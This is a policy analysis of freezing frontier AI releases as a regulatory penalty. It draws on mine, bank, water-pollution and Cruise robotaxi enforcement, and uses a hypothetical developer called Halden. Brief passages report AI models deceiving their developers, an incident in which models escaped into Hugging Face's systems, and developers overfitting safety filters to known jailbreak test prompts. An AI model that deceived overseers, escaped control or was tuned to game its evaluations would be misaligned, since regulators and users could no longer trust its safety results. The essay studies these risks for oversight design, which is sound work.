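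Polinsky and Shavell, in *Optimal use of fines and imprisonment*, credit Becker with first showing that the best fine equals an offender's entire wealth if offenders are indifferent to risk. But no legislature is likely to let a regulator take everything a developer owns over a failed test. Laws cap fines at amounts like California's $1 million per violation. A freeze can threaten a far larger loss, and it also keeps the faulty model off the market.

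Doubling the length of the freeze has the same effect on Halden's average result as doubling the chance of detection. But Becker showed that people who like taking risks respond more to the chance of punishment than to its size, and AI company founders may well be such people. *Certainty of Punishment* reports that field studies also tend to find that the chance matters more, though laboratory experiments find the opposite.

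Evidence from mines suggests that a regulator needs both higher fines and more frequent inspections. *Regulation enforcement* used mining data from 2004 to 2009, a period when both increased. Higher fines alone did not make mines safer, but accidents fell significantly when inspections also became more frequent. For AI, this is an argument for hiring more government testers before making freezes longer.

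### Why delay may cost an AI developer more than a bank

A bank under a growth cap keeps earning interest on its existing loans, and people will still want mortgages when the cap is lifted. But a frontier model may earn most of its profit in the few months before a competitor matches it. If H-5 would lead the market for six months, a 13-week freeze would take up half of that time. Halden has already paid to train the model, and it can't make up the lost sales later, when the model is outdated.

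A freeze can hurt a developer even if it is unprofitable. Investors value such a company for its future growth, which a freeze could slow, and customers who rebuild their products on a competitor's model during the freeze may not return. The penalty in Becker's formula should include these long-term losses, which could be much larger than the sales lost during the freeze.

But a short lead also makes skipping tests more tempting. If each day at the front of the market is worth more, so are the 30 days that Halden gains by skipping them. A close race therefore doesn't by itself make the threat of a freeze a stronger deterrent.

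The timing of the freeze matters more. Shimshack and Ward (2005) found in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* that regulators took more than five months on average to fine American paper mills after a violation. If a regulator took that long to act against Halden, H-5's lead would be nearly over, and Halden would lose little by withdrawing it. To deter Halden in that case, the regulator would need the power to hold back H-6 until Halden had fixed what went wrong with H-5.

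### Whether developers believe the threat

In the worked example, the freeze did not deter Halden when the regulator imposed it only half the time. Halden would skip the tests unless it expected the regulator to act in at least 82% of the cases that testers found.

Officials can be reluctant to impose a severe penalty. Becker suggested that judges and juries might be unwilling to convict if the punishment was too harsh. An official deciding whether to freeze H-4 would hear from hospitals, software companies and perhaps government departments that use it. Others would warn that a foreign competitor might catch up. If Halden's managers expect officials to accept those arguments, they can treat the company as too important to stop.

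American mine regulators left a strong power unused in the same way. In 1976, explosions at the Scotia mine in Kentucky killed 23 miners and three inspectors. The operator had repeatedly corrected violations when inspectors cited them and then let them recur. Congress responded in 1977 with a special penalty for mines with a pattern of "significant and substantial" violations, meaning those serious enough to contribute to a real hazard.

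The penalty works much like a narrow freeze. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) notifies the mine's operator of a pattern of violations. If inspectors then find another serious violation within 90 days, they issue a withdrawal order, which requires everyone except the people fixing the hazard to leave the affected area. The notice ends if 90 days pass without a withdrawal order, or if MSHA inspects the whole mine and finds no serious violations, according to the Department of Labor (2025).

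The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) went more than three decades without successfully using its pattern-of-violations penalty. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *In 32 Years MSHA Has Never Successfully Exercised Its Pattern of Violations* (2010) attributes this to a lack of leadership and to years of argument among mine operators, unions and the rest of the industry. MSHA took almost 13 years to write its rules, which limited its power in ways Congress had not asked for. It issued its first notice in 2008 but did not enforce it after an independent review commission changed some of the underlying citations.

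In April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. A computer error had left the mine off MSHA's latest list of potential pattern violators. The inspector general also found that MSHA had not checked whether mines on the list were carrying out their corrective plans. A mine operator who knew this history would have had little reason to fear a withdrawal order for a pattern of violations.

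MSHA began using the power after the disaster. Under its old rules, it could count only final violations, so an operator could delay a notice by contesting citations. It also had to warn a mine before issuing a notice. MSHA's *Pattern of Violations* (2013) removed both restrictions. An AI law could fail the same way if a regulator had to spend years writing rules, or could not act until a developer had exhausted its appeals.

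The reforms did not make the penalty automatic. In 2023 a West Virginia coal mine met the criteria for a pattern of violations, but MSHA sent it a postponement notice, the Department of Labor reported. In the second screening of 2024 no mine met the criteria, according to Miners News' *MSHA*. That could mean the threat is working or that the criteria are too lenient, and the number of notices alone isn't enough to tell which.

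A company is more likely to believe the threat of a narrow penalty, because carrying it out does less damage. Clearing workers from one part of a mine disrupts much less than closing the mine, just as capping a bank's growth disrupts less than shutting the bank. Halden might doubt that any government would switch off H-4 for every hospital that uses it, but it would have less reason to doubt that a regulator would hold back H-5, which nobody depends on yet.

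The June order against Anthropic probably made American developers take the threat more seriously, but it lasted only 18 days. If Halden expected a freeze of that length and a 40% chance of getting caught, it would expect to lose about seven days of sales, too little to deter it from skipping 30 days of tests.

### Mines before and after a warning

Some of the few figures on firms threatened with a partial shutdown come from the old warning system of the US Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA). Between June 2007 and September 2009, MSHA sent 68 letters warning 62 mine operators that they might have a pattern of violations. Among the mines still operating at the next review, 94% had cut their rate of serious violations by at least 30%, and 77% had a rate at or below the national average for similar mines.

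The improvement didn't always last. Within about two years, 13 of the 62 had deteriorated enough to deserve a second letter. Supporters of the 2013 reform argued that operators had been doing just enough to get off the list and then slipping back. This is a reason to keep checking a developer after a freeze ends, as in the last stage of Halden's release plan.

Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the letters. MSHA picked mines when their records were at their worst, and some would have improved anyway. Suppose a mine averages 10 serious violations per inspection, with a range of 6 to 14. If MSHA sends a letter after an inspection that found 14, a return to the usual 10 will look like a 29% improvement, even if the operator ignored the letter.

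The figures after the 2010 reforms have the same weakness. The Department of Labor's *Recent Pattern of Violations reforms by MSHA led to significant improvements*, a 2015 news release, reported that serious violations had fallen 64% at mines that received a notice or a warning of one. The operators of those mines also reported a 50% drop in the rate of injuries that kept people off work. Serious violations fell 40% across the 200 mines that had the most, which might mean that other operators had also responded to the threat. But MSHA had issued only seven notices and was judging its own programme, and a disaster shortly before would have made many operators more careful anyway.

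Injury reports can also be wrong. Claims Journal (2011) reported that an audit of two West Virginia coal mines found 24 injuries that the mines had not reported or had reported inaccurately. Neither mine had received a warning in the previous screening. A regulator that measures deterrence by counting the failures developers report could be misled in a similar way, so it should rely on its own tests of their models.

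### Banks after an enforcement order

Research on banks has better comparison groups. *Enforcement actions and bank behavior* (Delis, Staikouras and Tsoumas, 2013) covers 3,688 formal actions against 2,658 American banks and bank holding companies between 2000 and 2010. It follows each bank for a year before and a year after the action, and compares it with banks that regulators had not punished.

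The version published in 2017, *Formal Enforcement Actions and Bank Behavior*, covers actions aimed at the core of a bank's financial soundness. On average, punished banks ended up with less risky assets and a smaller share of bad loans, but they did not raise more capital to absorb losses. Actions that came late in a bank's decline did less for its capital ratio, though the paper reports this finding with some caution.

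The 2013 draft reported less favourable results from the same kind of action, with a higher risk of insolvency and more volatile returns afterwards. It separately examined actions over weak internal controls and risk management, which are the closest banking equivalent of a careless safety team. Those actions stopped banks from taking on more risk and did not damage their finances. The draft suggested that this was because regulators had caught the problems earlier. If the same holds for AI, a modest order over Halden's poor testing might do more good than a severe one after H-4 has caused a disaster.

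Results from Italy are less encouraging. In *Bank Stability and Enforcement Actions in Banking*, Caiazza, Cotugno and colleagues studied 302 sanctions between 2005 and 2012, covering 3,588 directors, chief executives and other senior managers. The banks did not change their conduct or become more stable in the year after a sanction. One year may be too short to show an effect, although it is a long time for an AI developer.

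Making an order public also changes its effects. A 1989 change in the law required American bank regulators to publish their orders, and Kleymenova and Tomy (2021), in *Observing Enforcement*, compared the periods before and after. Once orders were public, regulators issued more of them and stepped in sooner. Punished banks improved their capital ratios and asset quality, but lost uninsured deposits and failed faster.

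Chicago Booth's *Teamwork Counts More for Men Than Women*, a roundup of several research papers, cites a 2020 draft of the study. In that draft, banks with a published order were 36% to 45% more likely to fail than banks punished under the earlier secret system, and they failed nearly nine months sooner. The savings and loan crisis was under way in 1989, but the results held when the study accounted for it.

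Halden's customers would probably take longer to leave than bank depositors, who can empty a bank in days. Still, publishing a freeze could cause Halden to lose customers long after the freeze ended. Publication would also let outsiders see whether the regulator was acting, which may be why bank regulators acted sooner once their orders were public.

*The real effects of banking supervision*, by Danisewicz, McGowan and colleagues, measures how severe orders against banks affected local economies. It covers 7,025 banks in 1,891 American counties from 1999 to 2011, concentrating on banks that operated in only one county and leaving crisis years out of the main analysis. A severe order reduced the growth of personal income per head in the county by 0.70 percentage points and raised unemployment by 0.16 points. Other banks in the county did not lend more to compensate. These effects did not appear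 in the following three years.

Becker preferred fines because they avoid those costs. The study doesn't measure deterrence, so we can't tell from it whether the orders were worthwhile.

Evidence of reform at individual companies is no clearer. Regulators penalised Wells Fargo again while its asset cap was in force, and a door plug blew off a Boeing jet just over three years after the 737 MAX grounding ended.

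### Whether other companies take notice

The best evidence of general deterrence comes from fines for water pollution. Shimshack and Ward studied 217 large pulp, paper and paperboard mills, using monthly records of two common pollutants. Regulators imposed just 24 fines for 423 violations, and the fines averaged only $48,000.

A fine on one mill reduced the chance of a violation across the state by about two-thirds over the next year. Almost all of the effect came from the regulator's reputation, and other mills improved nearly as much as the one that paid. In the second year the effect of reputation fell from 64% to about 27%, so a regulator would have to keep acting to maintain its reputation.

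The mills reported their own pollution, which could exaggerate the effect if managers hid more violations after seeing a neighbour fined. Shimshack and Ward checked whether mills reported different results when an inspector was present and found no sign that they did. In a later study, *Enforcement and over-compliance*, they found that many mills already within the legal limits cut their pollution further when regulators fined another mill.

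Shimshack and Ward counted 44 orders that carried no fine, including formal notices and consent orders, and found no detectable effect from them. This is a better argument against relying on warning letters to Halden than against freezes. A freeze also carries no fine, but it can cost a developer millions of dollars a week, while those orders did not count as meaningful monetary penalties.

Publicity alone can deter other companies. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration issued a press release when the penalty for unsafe working conditions passed a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) compared penalties just above and just below the cutoff, which were otherwise similar, to separate the effect of the press release from that of the penalty. He estimated that the agency would have needed 210 more inspections to improve compliance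 as much as one press release did.

*Regulation by shaming* (2020), a research summary from the American Economic Association, reports that after a press release about one workplace's safety violations, similar workplaces within about three miles had 73% fewer violations. The improvement appeared only where unions were strong, probably because bad publicity helped workers demand safer conditions and unions gave them the power to insist. Skilled AI researchers might have similar power over a developer, since competitors want to hire them, but they may have less reason to use it because a jailbreak threatens strangers more than staff.

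A freeze would probably get the attention of other AI developers, since the few companies at the frontier follow each other closely. But paper mills could largely control whether they broke the rules, by maintaining equipment and adjusting production, whereas even a careful AI developer can release a model with a jailbreak that nobody has thought of. The threat of a freeze can persuade Halden to run the 30 days of tests, but those tests can still miss problems.

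### How little evidence concerns freezes themselves

None of the bank studies separates the effect of a growth limit from the effects of the rest of the order. In the Danisewicz sample, severe actions included 744 formal agreements and 911 cease-and-desist orders, some of which may have restricted growth. Only 46 of the severe actions were of the type that regulators impose on banks with too little capital, and those orders limit growth. One typical such order also restricted dividends, bonuses and the interest the bank could pay on deposits. Any change in the bank's behavior could have come from any of those terms or from the publicity.

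No published study appears to isolate the effect of a growth limit. Researchers could adapt Johnson's method to attempt one, because the bank capital rule also has a fixed threshold. They could compare banks that fell just below it with banks that stayed just above. But a bank that falls below the threshold must also write a capital plan and faces limits on its dividends, so even this comparison would not separate the effect of the growth limit from the effects of the other requirements.

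For AI, almost the only evidence is that OpenAI accepted a limited preview of GPT-5.6 two weeks after the order against Anthropic. If fear of similar treatment played a part, it deterred OpenAI from refusing the government rather than from a safety failure.

It isn't evidence that GPT-5.6 became safer, since OpenAI did not disclose what it changed. A competitor could reasonably conclude from the events of June that it should agree to officials' requests, whether or not its safeguards were effective. To encourage better safeguards, a regulator would have to tie the freeze to a failed test and publish that rule in advance.

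Government testers could find out whether freezing one company deters safety failures at others. CAISI could record how many hours skilled testers need to break each developer's safeguards before and after a freeze. If the other developers' safeguards became harder to break, and improved faster than they had before the freeze, the threat of a freeze probably contributed. But the evidence would build up slowly, because an AI regulator would have only a handful of developers and, ideally, very few freezes to study. Shimshack and Ward had 24 fines and nearly 33,000 monthly observations.

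## How developers could evade or exploit a freeze

A freeze threatens a developer with a large loss, and better safeguards are only one way to avoid it. Halden could also keep the regulator from finding a fault, work around an order, or repair H-5 just well enough to pass the final test. Some of these tactics would be illegal, but others would be allowed unless the order specifically prohibited them.

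### Before an order

If Halden hears that testers have found a jailbreak in H-4, it could rush out H-5 before the freeze order arrives, since a freeze usually spares products already on sale. A developer can release a model before publishing its safety paperwork. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on the danger of losing control of a model.

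Bank regulators discourage a last-minute rush by measuring from a past date, as the Federal Reserve did with Wells Fargo's cap. An AI order could likewise cover every model released since the day the regulator told Halden about the jailbreak. Halden would then have to hold H-5 back or risk having to withdraw it from new customers. If Halden held it back and the finding proved wrong two weeks later, it would have lost $5.6 million, at the $400,000 a day assumed earlier.

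Publishing H-5 as a downloadable file would defeat an order completely, because nobody can recall the copies. Halden has little reason to do this, since it makes its money by selling access. A company that earns its profits elsewhere would lose less by publishing. No developer appears to have published a model to escape an order. Because the damage would be permanent, though, a law could require 30 days' notice before anyone publishes a frontier model. The notice period would delay researchers and small companies that rely on free models, and the law would not bind developers abroad.

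If a failed test can trigger a freeze, a developer may also prefer not to run the test. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 proposal for AI insurance, describes similar behaviour after cyberattacks, when companies sometimes favour lawyers over safety engineers and bury investigators' findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. A regulator could require a fixed set of tests and treat a missing result as grounds for a hold, as the FDA does with missing data. But a fixed list goes out of date quickly, and testing for old attacks leaves less time to look for new ones.

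Finally, Halden might find a problem and not disclose it, which the law may permit. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a paper on preventing AI systems from acting against their developers' intentions, notes that California defines a reportable incident narrowly. A model's deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Nearly every incident the paper discusses appears to fall outside this definition. The escape of OpenAI's models into Hugging Face's systems did too, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked the state to strengthen it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

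A developer that doesn't report an incident may have missed it rather than hidden it. *Deviant Machines* notes that Anthropic's first scan of its own records missed one of four incidents, and that its offline monitoring does not cover all internal use. The paper recommends that developers report the incidents they contained as well as those they failed to contain. This would give a regulator a much better idea of what is happening inside a company, but the regulator's staff would have to sort through many trivial reports to find the serious ones.

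### The Cruise robotaxi

Cruise, a General Motors (GM) subsidiary that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, lost its permit partly because it left out information. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had let it operate without a safety driver, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) had let it charge for rides.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs a crash on the night of October 2, 2023. A human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in a crosswalk, threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane, and fled. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact, so a fraction of a second later the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour before it stopped again.

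By the time Cruise spoke to regulators and the press the next day, more than 100 people at the company knew about the dragging, including the chief executive. Different audiences got different accounts:

- City officials saw the full video and discussed the dragging with Cruise.
- The DMV says the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that nobody from Cruise mentioned any further movement. It learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video on October 13.
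- The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, received the full video on October 3. But Cruise's written reports of October 3 and October 11 left out the dragging. Cruise first described it in a report on November 3, according to the consent order that the company later signed with NHTSA.
- Journalists saw a video that ended at the moment of impact.

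Koopman attributes much of this to managers who felt under siege and feared more bad press. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors. According to Cruise, the firm concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators in the October 3 briefings. The company had played, or tried to play, the full video, and a poor internet connection may have interrupted it.

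The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023, on the grounds that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information (*Order of Suspension*, 2023). Cruise had to stop commercial service until it showed that it had corrected the deficiencies. The suspension had no fixed length, and Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver on board (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). This was close to a plan-completion freeze, except that it also took away a service people were already using.

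The fines were small. Cruise offered the CPUC $75,000, and a judge asked why it should not pay $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld the full details (CPUC). Cruise paid the higher sum, the most the commission could impose (Kachwala and Shepardson, 2024). NHTSA's consent order added $1.5 million in September 2024. In November, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with the intent to influence its investigation. It paid another $500,000, and prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). The charge concerned the written report, so it doesn't contradict Quinn Emanuel's finding about the briefings, but it makes a bad connection a less plausible explanation for the whole episode.

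The three penalties totaled about $2.1 million. GM had spent nearly $10 billion on Cruise since 2016, according to IoT World Today's *GM Stops Funding Cruise Self-Driving Taxis*. The rest of the fallout hurt Cruise far more than the fines did. The chief executive resigned, ten other employees involved in the briefings left, and Cruise cut its workforce by 24%. On December 10, 2024, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, citing the time and money needed to expand it and growing competition. GM did not mention the suspension, but more than a year without driverless service in California probably made it harder for Cruise to compete.

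Koopman writes that Cruise's failure to disclose the dragging, rather than the crash itself, was arguably the main reason it had to shut down its operations. That is plausible but hard to prove, because the DMV's first reason for the suspension was the car's behavior. Cruise might have lost its permit even if it had been completely honest, and managers at another company could conclude that honesty would not save them.

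### When silence pays

Suppose Halden's own staff discover the jailbreak before anyone else does. If Halden reports it, a freeze follows for certain. If Halden hides it, the freeze follows only if someone finds out. Halden will report, if it cares only about money, when

cost of the freeze after reporting < chance of discovery × (cost of the freeze after discovery + penalty for hiding)

The table uses the earlier invented figures, a loss of $400,000 a day and a 40% chance of discovery.

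| Rule | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of hiding | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-week freeze either way | $36.4 million | $14.6 million | Hide |
| Same, plus a $1 million fine for hiding | $36.4 million | $15 million | Hide |
| Same, plus a $60 million fine for hiding | $36.4 million | $38.6 million | Report |
| Five-week freeze for reporting, 13 weeks for hiding | $14 million | $14.6 million | Report |

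A law that freezes every developer with a serious fault, and treats them all alike, gives a developer that finds one a strong reason not to disclose it. A fine on the scale of California's maximum barely weakens that incentive.

The last row follows an idea from Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), which added self-reporting to the kind of model that Becker used. Violators will report themselves if they pay slightly less for doing so than they could expect to lose by hiding. The discount hardly weakens deterrence, because a developer deciding whether to be careless faces an average loss of $14 million instead of $14.6 million. Kaplow and Shavell found two gains from self-reporting. The authorities don't have to detect people who report themselves, and those people face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one.

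In the example, a small drop in the estimated chance of discovery would reverse Halden's choice. At 35%, it would go back to hiding the failure. A $20 million fine for concealment would make reporting cheaper as long as the chance of discovery was above about 25%.

A freeze complicates the theory because it is a protection as well as a penalty. The regulator can halve a fine to reward honesty, but it can't let Halden sell H-5 before the jailbreak is fully repaired. It could instead move Halden's repair to the front of the testers' queue and limit the order to the faulty part. A company caught hiding a fault would justifiably wait longer, because the regulator would have to recheck everything else the company had submitted, as the FDA did with Ranbaxy.

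### Safe harbours and whistleblowers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a safe harbour along these lines. A developer that finds a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly and corrects it could receive immunity or a lower penalty, with exceptions for serious violations and bad faith. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also concludes that such incentives may make incident reporting more effective.

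Prosecutors gave Cruise credit for its cooperation, including the release of Quinn Emanuel's findings, although it began cooperating only after learning that the government was investigating. An AI law should save its largest discount for a developer that reports before anyone asks. Otherwise Halden would lose very little by waiting to see whether the regulator noticed.

Aviation goes further by separating learning from punishment. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends the European Union's system as a model for AI. That system combines compulsory and voluntary reports, removes identifying details, and doesn't punish honest mistakes, a principle called "just culture". Removing names would work less well for AI. An anonymous report about one of Europe's many airlines could concern any of them, but with only about five frontier developers, a few technical details could reveal the company.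 A regulator also can't freeze a company it can't identify. Confidential reports would suit near misses, which other developers could learn from, but serious faults would still need a report that names the company.

Whistleblowers change the calculation by making discovery more likely. Suppose 100 people at Halden know about the jailbreak, as more than 100 knew about the dragging at Cruise, and each has a 0.5% chance of telling the regulator. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one will do so is

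1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

If legal protection raised each person's chance of speaking up to 2%, the chance that at least one would do so would be 87%. Hiding the failure would then cost Halden an expected $31.6 million, and reporting it would be cheaper even if the regulator imposed an 11-week freeze on a developer that reported. Real colleagues influence each other, so the true figures could be much lower, especially if managers make clear that they want silence.

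California protects some of these people. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that the state covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. Late amendments narrowed the group, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). New York's law has no equivalent protection. An engineer who came across Halden's jailbreak while working on the billing system might have no protection in either state.

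A better whistleblower law would protect everyone who works on or with a model, including contractors. At Cruise, contractors in a remote-assistance centre in Arizona were the first to see that a robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian. Wider protection would bring in more mistaken and malicious reports, and some people would reveal trade secrets unrelated to safety. A secure channel to the regulator would limit the leaks, but someone would still have to investigate the reports.

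### While the freeze is in force

After a freeze order, Halden could try relabelling H-5 as an update to H-4. The capability tests described earlier would catch a large jump, but Halden would still have some say over which changes get tested. Kwon and Casper found that the European code of practice and the state laws let developers decide which changes are important enough to disclose, so small changes could add up unnoticed between reports.

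NHTSA's consent order required Cruise to summarise its material software updates every 90 days. For a frontier model, 90 days is too long, and a complete automatic log would be better than a summary. Halden would have to build the log and the regulator would have to check samples of it, which could slow even routine work.

Halden might also license H-5 to a partner that sells it under another name, or launch it through a subsidiary abroad. In April 2024, Cruise legally returned to the road in Phoenix, Arizona, with human drivers, while California still barred its driverless service. This shows how much a company can do outside one regulator's territory. NHTSA's order was national and bound Cruise's "parents, subsidiaries, affiliates, successors, and assigns". An AI order could use similar wording and forbid Halden to supply H-5 to anyone under any name. Partners that had done nothing wrong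 would then lose a model they had paid for, and foreign governments might resent an American agency deciding what their citizens could use.

Internal use is harder to see. Halden could keep benefiting from H-5 during a freeze by having it write code and run experiments for H-6. Kwon and Casper point out that internal versions often have fewer safeguards, and that some will comply with any request. California and New York require quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, but neither defines the "extensive" use that calls for a review, and neither asks for the underlying test data. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody, so its ban on noncompliant deployment would not cover a model used only internally.

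*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists four kinds of information a regulator could request: what the model can do, how staff use it, what safeguards it has, and who is responsible for it. Halden could provide these every month during a freeze, but the files would reveal much of its research plan. A leak to a competitor could cost Halden more than the freeze, so the regulator would need very good security.

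A developer can fully obey an order and still soften its effect by training new models during the freeze. A 13-week freeze on releases shortens H-5's time on the market, but if training continues, H-6 can still arrive on schedule. After a longer freeze, Halden could have two or three finished models to launch on the same day, and testers would have to check them all at once. Caps on banks are not a good precedent here, because a bank can't make loans in secret during a cap and hand them out when it ends.

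The regulator could require Halden to release the waiting models one at a time, perhaps four weeks apart, and to put each through the stages described earlier. This spreads out the testing but could delay a safer model until after an older one is released. Halden should therefore be free to drop H-5 and start with H-6, as long as H-6 passes the same tests.

### At the exit

Halden has to pass a test to end the freeze, and rigging the test may be cheaper than fixing the fault. Volkswagen rigged emissions tests of its diesel cars with software that detected the tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only while they were running. American regulators exposed the scheme in 2015. Halden could use a simpler method. If it knew the 3,000 prompts that the testers planned to use, it could train its filter to block those prompts and very little else.

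The testers could share 1,000 prompts with Halden and keep the other 2,000 secret. If the filter stopped 99.9% of the shared attacks but only 90% of the secret ones, Halden would have tuned it to the shared prompts without fixing the wider weakness. But secrecy also hurts an honest developer, whose engineers can't easily repair a failure they aren't allowed to see. After each attempt, the testers could reveal the attacks that got through and write new ones for the next round. Writing new attacks takes skilled testers away from other models, so the regulator might charge Halden for every round after the second.

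Halden could also look for a friendly auditor. According to Smith (2024), a legal scholar, Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and GM, and the firm's report quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but did not cover GM's. The report may still be accurate, and the firm was very critical of Cruise's former managers, but a client can influence an investigation just by setting its scope.

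The frontier developers due to hire external auditors by the end of December will choose the auditors themselves, and they have set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). They may therefore choose auditors before knowing what standards the auditors will apply.

If the regulator picks the auditor for a decision to lift a freeze, as suggested earlier, it should also set the scope of the audit and charge the developer for it. Replacing private auditors with government testers would remove the commercial pressure but could add political pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at CAISI, which the government has since renamed, were informally reporting to a White House office, which had raised concerns about their independence. If the White House wanted Halden back on the market,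 or off it, testers who answered to the White House would find it hard to disagree.

A developer can also hand over so much material that reviewers miss the important pages. Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 200,000 documents to investigate one crash. A team of 20 government analysts, each reading 50 documents a day, would need 200 working days to read that many. The tactic would be especially useful under a law that let a model go on sale when the regulator missed its deadline.

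The regulator could ask Halden for a short summary that lists every failed test, signed by a senior executive, with a heavy penalty for leaving one out. The deadline would run only from the day the submission was complete. An official could then stall by repeatedly calling the submission incomplete, so the regulator should have to name everything missing within, say, five working days.

### Complaints from rivals

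When regulators stopped HDFC from issuing credit cards, its competitors gained millions of accounts. Halden's competitors would have the same reason to welcome a freeze on H-5, and some could supply the evidence for one because they employ experts in breaking safeguards and have plenty of computing power. A rival could withhold its best jailbreak until the week of Halden's launch, or exaggerate a minor one.

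A rival that reports a safety failure may be right even if it would benefit from a freeze. A source's interests can also be mixed. Amazon, which reported on Fable 5, was a large investor in Anthropic and develops its own models. A regulator can try to reproduce the reported result, since studying the source's motives won't settle whether it is correct.

Suppose only four in ten complaints from rivals describe a real and serious weakness. With the earlier figures, a freeze does more good than harm only if at least 62.5% of the findings behind it are correct, so the regulator should not freeze a model on a rival's complaint alone. But ignoring the complaints would leave four dangerous models on sale for every ten complaints. If independent testers who are right 90% of the time check all ten, they will on average confirm 3.6 of the real weaknesses and 0.6 of the false ones. About 86% of the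 confirmed complaints would be correct, which is enough to justify a freeze.

The regulator could also make abuse less attractive by requiring a rival that reports a weakness to hand over its full method, declare what it stands to gain, and run the same attack on its own model. If the attack works on both models, both companies have a fault to repair. But a developer that expects to find the same weakness in its own model might then not report it. With so few companies at the frontier, they might even tacitly agree not to report each other. A rival that reports a shared weakness should therefore get the same discount as a developer that reports itself.

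A competitor could also file dozens of complaints about trivial jailbreaks to distract regulators from real incidents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that attackers could abuse incident reports for this purpose. Sorting complaints by severity before testing them would help, as would limiting how many untested complaints a company can have open at once. Outside researchers and watchdogs should have a separate queue because they have no competing model to sell, and a limit meant for Halden's rivals could silence them.

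## Wrongful freezes, their costs to others, and legal safeguards

If a regulator freezes a model because of an exaggerated complaint, the freeze hurts others besides the developer. Customers lose a product they had built on, and security teams may lose their best tool for finding bugs. Officials can also use the power to punish a company they dislike. Legal safeguards reduce both risks, but most of them take time, which matters if the model really is dangerous.

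### What a freeze costs other people

Legion, a startup that makes software for lawyers, was building Fable 5 into its tools for drafting and managing cases when Anthropic switched the model off. It employs developers in Canada, so the June ban on foreign users applied to them, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Legion sued the US government on June 23 (The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026)). It asked a judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion said in its complaint that each day of the ban disrupted its product and operations, according to Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable*.

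Few customers can have come to depend on Fable 5, because it had been on sale for only about three days. Withdrawing a model after a year would hurt customers far more, because they would have designed and tested their own software around it. An order that stops only new customers, like BaFin's limit on N26, avoids most of this damage.

Security teams objected that a model that can find software flaws for attackers can also find them for the software's owners, who can then fix them. Dozens of cybersecurity experts signed a letter urging the government to lift the ban, according to eWeek's *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic, Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts* (2026). Officials seem to have accepted part of the argument, since they restored Mythos 5 first to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (Fortune (2026)). Nobody has published a count of the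 flaws that went unfixed in the meantime. A future order could exempt vetted defenders from the first day, unless the regulator is worried that the developer has vetted them badly.

A freeze may also help foreign competitors. Suppose Halden leads its closest foreign rival by six months. A 13-week freeze on sales of H-5 would give the rival time to win customers, but Halden's technical lead would shrink only if the order also stopped it from using H-5 internally or training H-6. This objection is therefore much stronger against broad orders than narrow ones.

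The June order applied to allies as well as adversaries, and President Trump refused when Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, asked for an exemption, according to Gizmodo. A foreign company that suddenly loses access to an American model has a reason to look for a supplier at home.

The best figures on how regulation delays AI come from Europe. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Relative to the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK. The paper tentatively identifies regulation as the main cause in 56 of these 68 cases. Most of the regulatory problems came from data-protection law, especially over training on personal data. Nine cases had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power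 or poor support for local languages.

These delays rarely kept Europeans from the top-ranked model at the time. The UK never waited for one. The EU waited once, when the web version of Claude 3 Opus arrived 71 days late, although developers there could build on the model from the start. Delays also became less common over time, and the researchers found none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026.

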